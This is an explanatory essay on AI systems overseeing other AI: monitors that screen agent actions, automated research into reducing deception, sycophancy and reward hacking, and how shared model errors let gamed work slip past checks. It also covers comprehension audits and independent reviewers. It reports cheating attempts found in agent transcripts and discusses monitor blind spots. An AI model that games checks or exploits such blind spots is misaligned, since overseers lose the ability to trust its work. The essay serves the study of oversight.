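|---|---|---|
| Record | Group users' comments into measurable kinds of behaviour | Obtain consent and decide what each event is evidence of |
| Reward | Predict people's reactions and score work against written criteria | Decide how much each quality is worth |
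| Grade | Write, attack and repair graders | Approve changes and confirm that honest work still passes |
| Evaluate | Build tests and judge answers | Choose what to measure and check a sample of verdicts |
| Detect | Screen every action and rank suspicious cases | Look for new kinds of gaming and check what the monitor passed |
| Correct | Try many remedies for a measured failure | Decide which failures matter and look for side effects |
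| Approve | Review code and, at some companies, approve certain changes | Take responsibility for a release |

AI does a larger share of the work in detection than in any other oversight duty. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached people. People therefore depend heavily on the automated ranking. As in the invented sampling plan, they would need to read some random transcripts to learn what the ranking misses.

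For correction, the most ambitious test is the project on ten kinds of failure mentioned earlier, which Anthropic released in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to reduce misbehaviour such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it. The study measured

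share of safety gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

For example, if training raised a model's score on honesty tests from 60% to 94%, it would close 85% of the gap to a perfect score.

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

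Anthropic also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods in up to eight hours each, and Claude's methods scored higher. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But the researchers could not test and refine their methods, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one deception run. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study shows that an agent can search effectively when it can measure its progress, but not that Claude has better research judgement. Anthropic suggests using Claude to find promising methods for people to refine.

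### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement more directly in its June 2026 essay. It looked at sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Several models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between each model's suggestion and the researcher's decision.

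The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 points. However, Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the result does not show that Claude makes better decisions in general. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's decision was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

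If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons at weak moments and 20% at strong ones, it would win more than half overall only if at least 68% of moments were weak. Nobody knows the real proportion. The second set also shows that the judge did not always favour Claude, though it could still have had a smaller bias. The test is better for comparing successive models than for deciding whether to replace the researcher.

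Anthropic's September 2026 automation index estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. More than 90% of the work involves at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

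Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. If those models tend to overstate Claude's contribution, the index will too, and switching rating models could look like a change in the work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company intends the method to be reproducible and open to third-party validation. Outsiders could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

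### Errors that models share

Using one model to check another works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the hypothetical assistant's 1,000 gamed tasks. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 10 tasks. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 50 tasks will get past both. If they miss exactly the same 100 tasks, the second monitor won't catch any that the first missed.

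A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first monitor. A person who catches 60% of gaming, independently of the first monitor, would find 60 of the 100 tasks that monitor missed. The similar second monitor would find only 50, even though it catches 90% of gaming overall. People cannot read every unflagged task, but they can check a random sample to estimate how much gaming both monitors miss.

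In Anthropic's study of the ten failures, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents that share one set of assumptions may all overlook the same alternative. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts for cheating, and it found attempts in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. But a Claude monitor may overlook tricks that seem reasonable to another Claude model.

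### How to divide the work

One view is that people should still choose the goals and give final approval, even if AI does nearly everything in between. The best argument is that choosing a goal involves value judgements that no benchmark can settle, and someone has to answer for the consequences. But approval can become a formality. An approver who knows a change only through an AI summary will share the summary's mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output.

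Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*. An auditor selects a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. At least one of them must understand each important part, though nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they understand it, but does not punish individuals. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. No AI company has tried the method yet, and the grading rules still need testing.

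A second view, *co-improvement*, holds that people and AI should do research together and make each other better at it. Li and colleagues, who built the HackBench test of monitors, tried this by having an agent create benchmarks for other agents with varying amounts of human help. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98 out of 100 on the one the agent made alone, so that test was too easy to be useful. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' objections, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent only a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when the person had written detailed instructions and selected the sources. The difference was smaller on a benchmark about avoiding dead-end research ideas, where Opus 5 scored 90.7 with the one-sentence aim and 84.4 with the more detailed help.

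These results support detailed human direction, but the person also supplied better material, and each result comes from only one run. Shared errors are a risk here too, because the model that wrote the benchmarks also attempted them and judged their quality. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models from other companies. They expect the human advantage to change as models improve. Their approach also needs detailed advice from experts, whose time is already scarce.

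The third view is that AI should do most of the oversight, with people auditing the results. The best argument for this is that a monitor can check every action, while people can read only a few transcripts. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could also do a huge amount of work testing and improving the evaluation methods themselves. Oversight could then keep pace with more capable systems.

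*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that this plan could produce convincing but faulty research even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research involves vague questions with no clear test of a right answer. Human audits may miss mistakes in one part of the research, and those mistakes can mislead people about the whole. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes automated projects that each produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and people who read the logs often got the wrong impression.

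Supporters can answer that people don't need to follow every step if they can check the result. People could choose the audit sample, use a different family of models for some of the checks, and plant known faults to see how many the whole system misses. This answer is strongest for work that a program can test directly, such as an invoice repair, and weaker for a claim that a new model is safe, because nobody has a complete test for that.

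### Independent reviewers

The people who check a system may have a reason to prefer one result. Suppose the invented assistant's training team earns a bonus when the reported success rate rises. The team could raise the rate without lying by choosing which disputed tasks to exclude, which model judge to use and when to rerun an evaluation. If five reasonable ways of scoring a version give results that vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, always reporting the highest would add about 1.2 points on average. The team also has less reason to look for gaming, because every case it confirms lowers the reported rate.

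An independent reviewer can fix the scoring method in advance, choose the sample and report to someone outside the team. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. The reviewer needs the power to delay a release, since a report that managers can ignore does little to change the team's incentives.

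Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an auditor may depend on the company for income or continued access to its models. They suggest making audits mandatory, not letting the company choose the auditor, having a separate board supervise the auditors, and regularly changing who audits each team.

Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could then examine unpublished company records, but Anthropic could end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. They would also need their own methods, because if they used Claude to read the transcripts of Claude agents, they could miss the same things as Anthropic's monitors, even if they were fully independent of the company.
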